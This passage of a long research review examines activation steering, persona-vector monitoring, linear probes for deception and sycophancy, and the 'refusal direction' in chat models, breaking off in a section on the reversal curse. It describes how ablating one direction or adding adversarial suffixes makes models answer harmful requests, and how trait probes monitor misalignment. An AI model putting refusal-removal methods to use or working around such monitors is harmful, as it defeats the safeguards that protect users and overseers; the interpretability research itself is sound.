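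On two AxBench subsets, the all-layer method with varying strength scored 0.87 and 1.12, against 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting, but it made the smaller model's answers noticeably less relevant. On a test of formatting instructions, such as a required number of sections, the best steering method beat prompting in two of four models and did worse in the other two, including Gemma 2 9B, where it scored 71.9% against 85.7% for prompting. Adding single-layer steering with varying strength to the prompt improved accuracy in all four models but made the answers somewhat less coherent.

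Steering can beat a plain instruction, but the version that does so learns from responses produced by an instruction, so it needs a working prompt first. Heyman and Vandeputte mention that hostile text in a conversation can override a prompt. That would be a good reason to prefer steering, but none of their three benchmarks measures resistance to such attacks.

### Making a vector from a description

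In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi, Owain Evans and colleagues automated the production of trait vectors. Their pipeline starts from a trait's name and a plain-language description. It generates five instructions that call for the trait, five that call for its opposite, 20 questions for building the vector and 20 for testing it. In the version Heyman and Vandeputte ran, the model answers each building question ten times under each instruction, which gives 1,000 responses for the trait and 1,000 for its opposite.

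A second language model scores every response for the trait and for coherence, and the pipeline discards responses that don't follow their instruction or make little sense. Activations are averaged over all the tokens of each remaining response, and the persona vector is the difference between the means of the two sets. This avoids one weakness of the earlier method because the vector can't reflect a difference between the answer letters A and B.

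Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, list three uses for the result: steering a model's output, monitoring a model during fine-tuning, and filtering out unsafe training data. Steering adds the vector. The other two only read activations, by computing how far an activation x extends along the vector:

p = (x·v) / |v|.

If v = (2, 0), an activation of (3, 5) gives a reading of 3, and an activation of (1, 5) gives a reading of 1. A rising average reading during fine-tuning would be a warning that the model is acquiring the trait.

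The pipeline can fail at its first step, which requires the model to display the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any "evil" examples, which left nothing to average. They had to use a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model, and that vector worked on the original.

Zeng and colleagues tried the method on 53 traits, far more than earlier studies. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait with a lower starting score was steerable if the vector added at least 10 points. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was neither. In gpt-oss-20b, only 18 were steerable. The vectors had the largest effect on traits that the models rarely show without steering, such as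 hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more useful for examining a model than for controlling it. Their data only partly supports this. A trait that starts with a score of 90 has little room to rise, and they never subtracted the vectors, so steering might still reduce the natural traits. They also used gpt-oss-20b to score all the responses, including its own.

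### A rival vector as the control

Researchers name a vector after the instruction that produced it, but an instruction can change several things at once. Telling a model to reason as a Kantian affects both whether it applies an ethical framework and which one. Comparing the resulting vector with a random one can't separate these effects. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) used a better control, a second vector built the same way for a rival framework.

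They chose two theories that give different reasons for a decision. Kantian deontology bases it on the rule behind an act, and act utilitarianism on how much welfare results. They posed 64 published moral dilemmas to three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3.5 9B), once with a neutral request for a decision and reasons, and once with a request to apply a defined framework. The vector was the average difference between the two prompts' activations at the final prompt token. Another model scored each steered answer from 0 to 1 for both frameworks, based on the reasons in the answer.

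Let Y_K(v) be the Kantian score under vector v. The specificity of the Kantian vector is

Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U),

where v_U is the utilitarian vector. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Kantian score is 0.50 without steering, 0.50 with a random vector and 0.70 with the Kantian vector. The vector appears to work. If the utilitarian vector also raises the Kantian score, to 0.69, the specificity is just 0.01, and nearly all of the gain comes from something the two vectors share.

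Xu and Sun averaged this measure over both frameworks and set a margin of 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on their scoring scale. They used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the difference is smaller than the margin, so failing to find a difference is not enough.

The first test used eight new dilemmas, chosen by a fixed rule before any steering results on them existed. Later tests added eight more, then another sixteen. Over all 32, the average specificity at the highest dose was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen, with upper bounds (0.035, 0.028 and 0.012) well below the margin. Written instructions easily separated the frameworks. Asking for one rather than the other changed that framework's score by between 0.81 and 0.99. The two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 5% to 33% of cases, depending on the model.

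The geometry agrees with this. Any two vectors split into a shared part and an opposing part,

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d.

If two vectors have equal length and cosine similarity c, their opposing parts make up (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had a similarity of 0.85 to 0.90, so the part that distinguishes them made up 5% to 7.5% of the squared length. The part they shared pointed in much the same direction as the vector for a request to apply an unspecified ethical framework.

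The main comparison is limited evidence that the vectors are interchangeable, because its doses were weak, between a sixth and a half of the average shift that the written instruction caused. On the new dilemmas, no vector raised its own framework's score enough to count as useful, and two vectors that do very little will look alike. Xu and Sun repeated the comparison on the first eight dilemmas at one and two times the full shift. Some of those results were too uncertain to classify. Two pairs of vectors in OLMo reached the margin, with specificities of 0.12 and 0.14, though one of the two also damaged the text. These differences were at most about a sixth of what prompting achieved.

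The Kantian scores also have a weakness. A second model scored some of the same answers, and its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first model's (0.22 to 0.34). No human raters checked them. Still, both models' scores showed the effect of prompting, and in both sets the vectors' specificity was below the margin.

This failure doesn't always occur. Xu and Sun's vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had a similarity of only 0.2 to 0.5, and each moved answers towards its own tone. At twice the full shift, specificity was between 0.22 and 0.28.

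These findings don't transfer directly to persona vectors, which are built differently. Xu and Sun contrasted a framework with a neutral request, whereas Chen and colleagues contrasted a trait with its opposite. Both sides of the trait contrast ask the model to take on a character, so the effect of that shared request should largely cancel out. The closest equivalent in the ethics experiment is the direction from one framework to the other. At its natural strength, it reproduced about a tenth of prompting's effect, no more than a random direction did. At higher strengths, it reproduced between a quarter and four tenths before the text deteriorated. Contrasting evil with harmlessness also doesn't separate evil from related traits such as rudeness.

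Vectors for related traits overlap. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared the directions for seven traits in four models. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility were broadly similar to one another, as were those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. In every model, the two groups opposed each other on average. A vector for one of these traits may therefore partly measure general good or bad behaviour.

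Overlap between trait vectors can have little practical effect. In an experiment from *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards "nervous" changed a correlated trait, "careless", only 18% as much as it changed "nervous". *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that removing the overlap, by forcing all the personality vectors to be at right angles to each other, made steering much less effective, so part of what the vectors share may be necessary for them to work.

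### Monitoring a trait and controlling it

In AxBench, a linear probe, which is a classifier that learns a weighted sum of the activations, was among the best methods at detection and one of the worst at steering. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found a similar gap between detection and steering for five broad personality traits in Llama 3.3 70B. The directions detected personality well and steered reliably when the model had to choose between fixed answers, but they had limited influence on free text or when the prompt contained additional context.

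A direction can probably detect a trait better than it steers because a detector only needs activations with the trait to lie further along the direction than those without it. If the direction also contains other things, the detector may still rank examples correctly, but steering adds all of those things to the model at once. AxBench somewhat overstates how good detectors are. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so much of the detection task didn't require access to the model's activations.

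Testing a detector on data unlike its training set is more demanding. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the characters differed most. They then trained probes on each new text's positions along those three directions instead of on its full activations. They repeated the procedure with sycophantic and blunt characters.

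On ten datasets, five for each behaviour, the three-number probes transferred better than ordinary probes for most combinations of training and test set, especially where the ordinary ones had done badly. They sometimes did worse when both sets came from the same source. That trade-off is reasonable for a monitor, which has to deal with conversations its developers did not foresee. Results with Llama 3 8B were broadly similar.

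The evidence is still thin. Some test sets had as few as 22 examples, and Mahadik and Skapars had tried several other families of deceptive character. If they used transfer scores to choose among the families, the gains would be overstated. The sycophancy datasets also split into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred poorly between them. This fits Tan and colleagues' suggestion that one label may cover several behaviours.

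Work on pretraining addresses another doubt, that persona vectors might be peculiar to one finished model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the training of OLMo 3 7B. Usable vectors appeared after as little as 0.22% of training, although the humour vector took much longer. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to their final versions, yet vectors from early in training could still steer the finished chat model. The results were largely similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, except that most of its early evil vectors had almost no effect on the chat version.

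These vectors evidently capture something that lasts through training. It is less clear whether each captures only its own trait, because the controls were random and shuffled vectors rather than vectors for other traits, and the evil and impoliteness vectors changed in parallel. Steering also had uneven effects. In one test on OLMo, the evil vector raised the average score from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100, but the standard deviation of the change was 26.5, more than twice the average gain.

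Mahadik and Skapars note that developers mostly use probes as a first filter that takes little compute and passes suspicious cases to a classifier that takes more. A vector that doesn't distinguish evil from rudeness causes some unnecessary checks when used this way, but steering with it changes the answer the user receives.

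## Whether refusal depends on one direction

The refusal vector that Panickssery and colleagues built hardly changed how a model answered in free text. Six months later, Arditi and colleagues found a vector with a much larger effect. Adding it made a chat model refuse to list the benefits of yoga, and removing its direction made chat models answer harmful requests they had previously refused. The researchers concluded that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

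That conclusion combines two claims. The first is that changing a model's activations along a single direction is enough to turn refusal on or off. The second is that the model relies on only this direction when it refuses. Later research mostly supports the first claim but gives good reasons to doubt the second.

### Choosing and testing the direction

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Qwen and Yi learned to refuse from example answers, and the other three learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. A result that holds in both groups is less likely to be specific to one training method.

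Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions from the fixed tokens that a chat format places between the user's instruction and the reply. To compare candidates quickly, they measured the probability that a reply would begin like a refusal, for example with "I cannot". They picked the candidate whose removal lowered this probability most, provided that adding it made the model likely to refuse harmless requests and removing it barely changed its answers to those requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block words like "I" without affecting the decision to refuse.

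Some models met the condition for adding the direction by a wider margin than others. With it added, the average score on harmless validation requests was equivalent to a 99.9% probability of refusal in Gemma 7B, but only 53% in Llama 3 70B.

To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, the researchers gave the models 100 new harmful requests. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but they refused less often and gave unsafe answers when the direction was ablated. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock refusal phrases, and used a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether each answer was harmful. They needed both measures because a model can avoid every stock phrase without giving a harmful answer. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an ablated model offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round.

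To test whether the vector was enough to cause refusal, they added it while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, such as the one about yoga. The models began to refuse these too.

The paper reports the refusal rates for both tests in charts, but it gives exact figures for six models on a different set of 159 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of these requests that a classifier judged each model to have carried out. In this test, the researchers removed the direction using a method mathematically equivalent to ablation.

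| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Removing the direction had a large effect on Qwen with or without a system prompt. With their default system prompt, the Llama 2 models still failed to carry out 77% to 96% of the harmful requests after the direction was removed. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its content doesn't fully explain the difference. So these models could apparently keep refusing most harmful requests without the supposedly necessary direction.

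Removing the direction did little damage to general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest these scores fell because some TruthfulQA questions, on subjects such as conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to what models refuse.

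The researchers also looked for signs that a model uses the direction when its activations aren't edited. Adversarial suffixes are odd-looking strings that can make a model answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length did not. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence comes from one suffix in one small model, but it is useful because it doesn't depend on changing the model's internals.

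### Why passing both tests doesn't make a direction unique

Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (3, 2). Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 2). Suppose also that the model's later layers respond only to another direction, (0.6, 0.8), and that the model refuses if the activation extends more than 2 units along it. Before the removal, the activation extends

3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4

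units along that direction. Afterwards it extends 1.6 units, which is lower but not zero. The model stops refusing, so (1, 0) passes the test of necessity.

A harmless request might have the activation (0, 1), which extends 0.8 units along (0.6, 0.8). Adding (3, 0) gives (3, 1), which extends 2.6 units, and the model refuses. The direction (1, 0) has therefore passed both tests, even though the later layers respond to (0.6, 0.8), which would also pass them.

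Two directions could also both pass the ablation and addition tests because they belong to different steps of one process. If a model first detects that a request is harmful and then prepares a refusal, interrupting either step would stop the refusal, and triggering either might start one. These tests can show that a direction affects refusal, but not that it is the only one that does.

### Cones of refusal directions

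Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started with a random vector, rather than averaging activations, and trained it to meet the same kind of tests. Removing the vector should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its other answers, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

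When ablated, the trained directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, with fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, but ablating the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the loss was 40% smaller on average. This fits the warning from Arditi and colleagues that their method for finding the direction was probably not the best one. It also means that refusal could be removed without some of the drop they saw on TruthfulQA.

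Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions in which every direction works. They trained a set of vectors b₁ to bₙ, all of length one and at right angles to each other, and tested the directions

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative.

These directions form a cone. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative, and it includes (0.6, 0.8). λ can't be negative because a negative value would push against refusal.

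They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect on refusal, especially in small models. Larger models may have more room for separate directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and only 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

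The cones show that many directions can control refusal, but a model that relies on just one direction could also have a cone. In the invented example above, only (0.6, 0.8) affects the decision, yet every direction in that quarter of the plane passes both tests. For example, removing (0, 1) from (3, 2) leaves (3, 0), which extends 1.8 units along (0.6, 0.8), below the threshold of 2.

The weaker results in higher dimensions are also compatible with a single underlying direction. If five directions are all at right angles to each other, they can't all be close to the same sixth direction, because at least one must have a cosine similarity to it of about 0.45 or less. A real model has many layers and isn't this simple, so the example doesn't fully account for the cones, but it does show that we can't count mechanisms by counting a cone's dimensions.

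An experiment on Gemma 2 2B gives somewhat better evidence that the directions do different things. For each harmful prompt, Wollschläger and colleagues tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one. This worked better than trying a single direction the same number of times with random variation in the output, but only when the number of attempts was small. With many attempts, random variation decided most outcomes.

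### Directions that don't affect each other

Two refusal directions may belong to the same mechanism even if they are at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction and ablated each in turn. Ablating one direction doesn't change the other at that point in the network, but it weakened the other in later layers, which process the altered activations.

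They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer l,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with μ ablated, λ),

and the same is true with λ and μ exchanged. In words, ablating either direction must not change how closely the activations line up with the other, at any depth in the network.

The search found several directions that roughly met this standard relative to both the difference in means and each other. Removing any one of them reduced refusals more than removing a random direction did, although each new direction had less effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, refusals fell further with each additional direction removed, and removing four or more together had a larger effect than removing the original direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this improvement.

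This is the best evidence against the idea that refusal depends on one direction. It seems that several partly separate signals contribute, and that the model refuses when their combined strength is high enough. The model doesn't seem to have complete backup mechanisms, because then removing one direction would leave refusals in place.

The directions may be less distinct than they appear, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained all of them to reproduce the same target answers, generated with the original refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may have limited the search for fully distinct mechanisms. They also enforced independence only at the last token of the prompt.

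Training can also find a direction that works when someone edits the model but plays no part in normal use. To check this, the researchers trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it and led the model to answer 36% of the harmful requests, about as many as ablating the direction did. Input text can therefore affect the direction. But the researchers also trained the suffixes to produce agreeable replies, so it isn't clear how many of the answers resulted from suppressing the direction.

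### Eleven reasons to refuse

Chat models also refuse requests that are not dangerous, for example because they lack the necessary information, can't produce a video, or have no childhood to remember. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, two concern things the model can't do, and two concern unclear or unanswerable questions. The last category covers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

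In Gemma 2 9B, cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and close to 0 for a few pairs. The small samples of 32 prompts on each side do not explain the differences, because the average similarity was between 0.96 and 0.99 when Joad and colleagues repeated the calculation with different prompts from the same source category.

The low similarities are weaker evidence against the original claim than they seem, because Arditi and colleagues studied only refusals of harmful requests, and most of the lowest figures involve categories that their experiment didn't cover. Among the six safety categories, similarities ranged from 0.51 (between general safety and unqualified professional advice) to 0.92 (between hate speech and help with crime). A difference in means also reflects the subject of the prompts, so two directions can differ even if the model refuses in the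 same way for both. The hate-speech direction, for example, will contain information about hate speech as well as about refusal.

Steering with the 11 directions changed the wording of the refusals. When the researchers added the direction for incomplete requests and asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that it didn't understand. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, it explained that it was an AI and couldn't steal. A second language model classed all 25 refusals sampled from Gemma under that direction as statements about Gemma's own abilities. The pattern was weaker in other models, such as Llama 3 8B, where the same direction most often produced refusals on grounds of safety (48%).

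### A shared trade-off

The same study also provides the best support for the single-direction account. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. They describe all the directions as acting like one control knob. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the 11 directions in Gemma.

| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
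|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

At a strength of 100, the directions look alike partly because the model refuses almost everything, and any vector strong enough to cause that would get the same scores. The middle rows are more informative and show large differences between directions at the same strength, but some of these arise because certain directions take effect at lower strengths. The direction for requests that treat the model as human, at strength 60, and the direction for requests for help with crime, at strength 30, both led the model to refuse 66% of the harmless requests and at least 98% of the harmful ones.

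This supports the idea of a shared trade-off, but Gemma refused so many harmful requests at every strength that the test could hardly have detected different trade-offs. Differences would be easier to detect in Llama 3 8B. At a moderate strength, the 11 directions led it to refuse between 46% and 60% of harmful requests and between 30% and 34% of harmless ones. The baseline for these figures is unclear, because the researchers say that the unsteered models refused exactly half of each group, but their detailed results for Llama start at 44% and 26%.

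Ablation had a less uniform effect. Joad and colleagues removed one direction, based on safety prompts, from Gemma and tested it on 47 requests per category that it had refused before the ablation. The model still refused 34% to 45% of the requests in each category involving missing abilities or unclear questions, but no more than 15% in any safety category. The direction that controls safety refusals evidently doesn't control every refusal.

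The researchers then removed the direction for each category separately. For ten of the 11, this led Gemma to answer no more than 4% of the requests it had previously refused. The researchers take this as a sign that the directions transfer poorly from one category to another, but removing a direction also had little effect within its own broad group of categories. Removing the hate-speech direction, for example, changed only 0.6% of the refusals in the safety and content-policy group.

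The choice of prompts seems to matter a great deal. One direction based on WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts, changed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. Another, based on a different selection of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts from the same collection, changed 76%. Because results varied this much within one source, a failure in this test is weak evidence that a category has its own mechanism.

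Adding a direction can cause refusals even if removing it doesn't prevent them. In the earlier example, suppose the model refuses above 1 unit instead of 2. Adding (3, 0) to the harmless activation still causes a refusal, because the resulting 2.6 units is above the threshold. But removing (1, 0) from the harmful activation leaves 1.6 units, so the model still refuses. Directions that overlap only partly with whatever the model responds to should often behave like this.

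Joad and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence for a shared component, and both need qualifying. They report in their main table that a direction built from all 11 categories changed 70% to 87% of refusals in the three models, but their appendix gives averages of only 35% to 46% for this method. The main table's figures match the best results from other ways of selecting prompts, and Qwen's figure comes from a selection that used only WildGuardMix. A direction from varied sources can still have a broad effect, since a mixed selection limited to short prompts with clear refusals averaged between 51% and 79%.

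The other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. For each of 11 categories, the researchers listed the 1,000 features that fired most disproportionately on refused requests. In each of three layers of Gemma, nearly 900 features appeared on all 11 lists. However, the researchers used only the top ten features per category in their steering experiments, and lists a hundred times as long may contain many features that have little to do with refusal.

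### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Arditi and colleagues had left open whether their direction represented refusal or harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token before the model's reply. Arditi and colleagues had searched only positions after the instruction, so they could not have found a signal specific to the instruction's last token.

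Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart in their activations. Zhao and colleagues therefore examined harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused. They measured whether the activations for these requests were closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for answered harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. By the last token before the reply, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, although in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers.

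They computed a harmfulness direction at the first of these positions and a refusal direction at the second. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding the harmfulness direction still led Llama 3 to refuse 94% of harmless requests at the best layer, compared with 100% for the refusal direction, but it was much less effective in the other two models.

Their next experiment is more persuasive because it distinguished the effects of the two directions. After each request, the researchers asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction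 produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The harmfulness direction seems to do more than make agreeable words more likely, because it also causes refusals when the extra question is absent. The refusal direction, however, seems to mostly push the model towards negative replies.

Fine-tuning also separated the harmfulness and refusal signals. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their activations at the end of the instruction remained about as close to the harmful group as before. Some prompts designed to get around refusal weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Prompts that relied on persuasion sometimes weakened both.

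The harmfulness direction can therefore be used to monitor for harmful prompts. On Qwen2, it detected 75% of successful persuasion prompts, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful content. It did worse than Llama Guard 3 on harmful requests hidden inside elaborate prompt templates, detecting 54% compared with 91%.

The separation between harmfulness and refusal may not be the same in every model. In Gemma, Joad and colleagues computed one direction by contrasting refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, and another by contrasting refused harmless requests with answered harmless ones. The two should be similar if both mainly reflect refusal, but their average cosine similarity was about 0.1 on the main data and 0.4 in a comparison with a different dataset. They conclude that the usual refusal direction is specific to the contrast between harmful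 and harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with refused harmless requests grouping with refused harmful ones just before the reply.

The two groups used different models and measurements, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Refused harmless requests are also fairly rare, and the direction based on them was less stable than the others. But the disagreement means the name "refusal direction" still describes what the direction does more reliably than what it represents.

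### Models that reason before they answer

An ordinary chat model has to begin refusing or complying with its first word, while a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often a long one, before it replies. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested whether the original finding applies to reasoning models. The project came from SPAR, the programme in which the refusal research began, and Andy Arditi also worked on the original paper.

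The study covered four open models. Three of them, Qwen3 8B and two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama and Qwen, had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had been explicitly trained to reason about safety policies.

They first checked whether the chain of thought affects refusal at all. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the chain determines the outcome, the scores should vary between chains but not among answers that follow the same chain. For example, if one chain always leads to 0 and another always leads to 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 over all the answers but 0 within each chain.

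Fixing the chain of thought reduced the variation in all four models. In gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was fixed. For many prompts, then, the decision was not final when the reasoning began.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for when the outcome was settled, using 32 prompts per model for which different chains gave opposite results. In the Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled it. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 continuations each. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was usually settled more gradually.

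They then computed a difference in means between prompts the models consistently refused and prompts they consistently complied with. One version averaged over tokens at the end of the prompt, and the other over the chain of thought. Ablation made all four models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also reduced scores on tests of reasoning, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. In the original experiment, the largest models had lost at most 1.4 percentage points on the three general tests.

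Damage to the models' reasoning, rather than surviving refusals, may explain some of their apparent resistance to ablation. The judge gave higher scores to specific and convincing answers, and the researchers counted unfinished answers as 0. A model that tried to comply but wrote something vague, or never finished, would score much like one that refused.

The comparison with chat models is also indirect, because the two projects used different requests, judges and tests of ability. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so a small disturbance at each token has more chances to do harm. The results show that the original method, which did little harm to chat models' abilities, doesn't work as well on these four reasoning models. But they cover only two ways of computing a direction, so a better direction may still exist.

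### Control and representation

The original result has held up well as a claim about control, for the behaviour and kind of model that Arditi and colleagues studied. Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference in means as a baseline in newer chat models and found it effective, though in many of them, particularly the Qwen 2.5 models, most candidate directions had too many side effects. In the reasoning models, control is weaker and has greater drawbacks. Arditi and colleagues had warned that their findings might not extend to untested models, so this limits their result but doesn't mean they overclaimed.

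The abstract goes too far when it says that erasing the direction "prevents" a model from refusing harmful instructions. The researchers' own figures for Llama 2 with its default system prompt contradict this. The researchers reasonably argue that an attacker with the model's weights can leave out the system prompt. That matters for security, but it doesn't make the direction necessary for refusal when the prompt is present.

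The claim about representation was never as well supported, because ablation and addition can't identify a unique direction. The independent directions and the separate harmfulness signal both count against it. The shared trade-off doesn't establish it, since several internal signals can feed into the same decision and produce the same behaviour. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that one direction carries everything from recognising harm to writing the refusal, but no one has shown how many signals there are or whether they are the same in every model family.

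## The reversal curse and the objections to it

The reversal curse is a model's failure to learn "B is A" from training on "A is B". Berglund and colleagues tested for it in three experiments, two using invented material and one using real families.

### Invented people and real parents

For the main experiment, GPT-4 invented people and descriptions, and the researchers divided the pairs into three groups of 30. In one group the name always came first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of..."), and in another the description did ("The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne"). The third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed. Every fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the original order. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on the documents, the researchers asked it about facts from the first two groups, using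 wordings that were not in the training data. The percentages of exactly correct answers below are from the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The score of 50.0% is partly an effect of the marking, because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

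A model might still have learned something too weak to show up in its answers. To check, the researchers gave models the description from a name-first fact and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They tested four model sizes with three training runs each, and none of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference. A test on 30 names could miss a small effect, but in 11 of the 12 runs the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one.

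Changing the learning rate, the batch size or the model (to Llama-7b) did not change the result, nor did using a dataset of 40,000 documents. In the second experiment on invented material, which used instructions, models trained on "Answer this question with this answer" later gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, while models trained on "Answer with this when you see this question" did so less than 7% of the time.

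The experiment with celebrities is weaker evidence. GPT-4's 79% for parents and 33% for children come from different sets of questions. The researchers asked for the child only in the 1,573 cases where GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its score for naming parents on those pairs was 100% by construction. This excluded any pair for which GPT-4 could name the child but not the parent. The researchers also chose the celebrities for their fame, so the parents' names are much rarer in text than the children's. They found the same pattern in Llama models that had not been trained to protect people's privacy, which ruled out such training as the cause of GPT-4's gap. Their leading example was awkward because Tom Cruise's mother appears in print under several names, and one of the researchers later agreed that they should have picked another.

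### Whether the training format caused the failure

In *Is the Reversal Curse Real?*, Mayne (2023) questioned whether the failure was caused by the models or by the way the researchers had fine-tuned them. OpenAI's service accepted each training example as a prompt and a completion. If training counts only errors in the completion, a model that receives "Daphne Barrington is" as the prompt is not trained to produce her name. Readers who discussed the post at the time reported that Mayne had put the whole sentence in the completion and that GPT-3.5 could then sometimes answer in reverse, at least when the name was Tom Cruise.

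The original set-up did not have this flaw. Berglund and colleagues state in their appendix that they also counted errors in the prompt during training, so they did train their models to produce the names. Llama-7b, which they trained without OpenAI's service, failed in the same way.

The test with Tom Cruise needs a control that asks about descriptions of other people, because training on many sentences about one man may simply make a model more likely to output his name. The original paper includes a check of this kind for the reverse direction. The researchers trained Llama-7b on 30 variations of one fact using prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a set of numbers to put in front of the text. After this training, the correct name was no more likely to follow the matching description than unrelated text. Mayne's objection therefore does not hold for the published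 experiments, although it was sensible to check.

Some readers also objected that "is" does not always express identity, because "the apple is red" does not imply that red is the apple. That is true, but each invented description was meant to identify one person, so "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" is a reasonable question.

### What next-token training rewards

A more common reply was that nobody should be surprised. A model that reads from left to right learns to predict each token from those before it. From the sentence "A is B" it learns three things:

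p(A), p(is | A) and p(B | A is),

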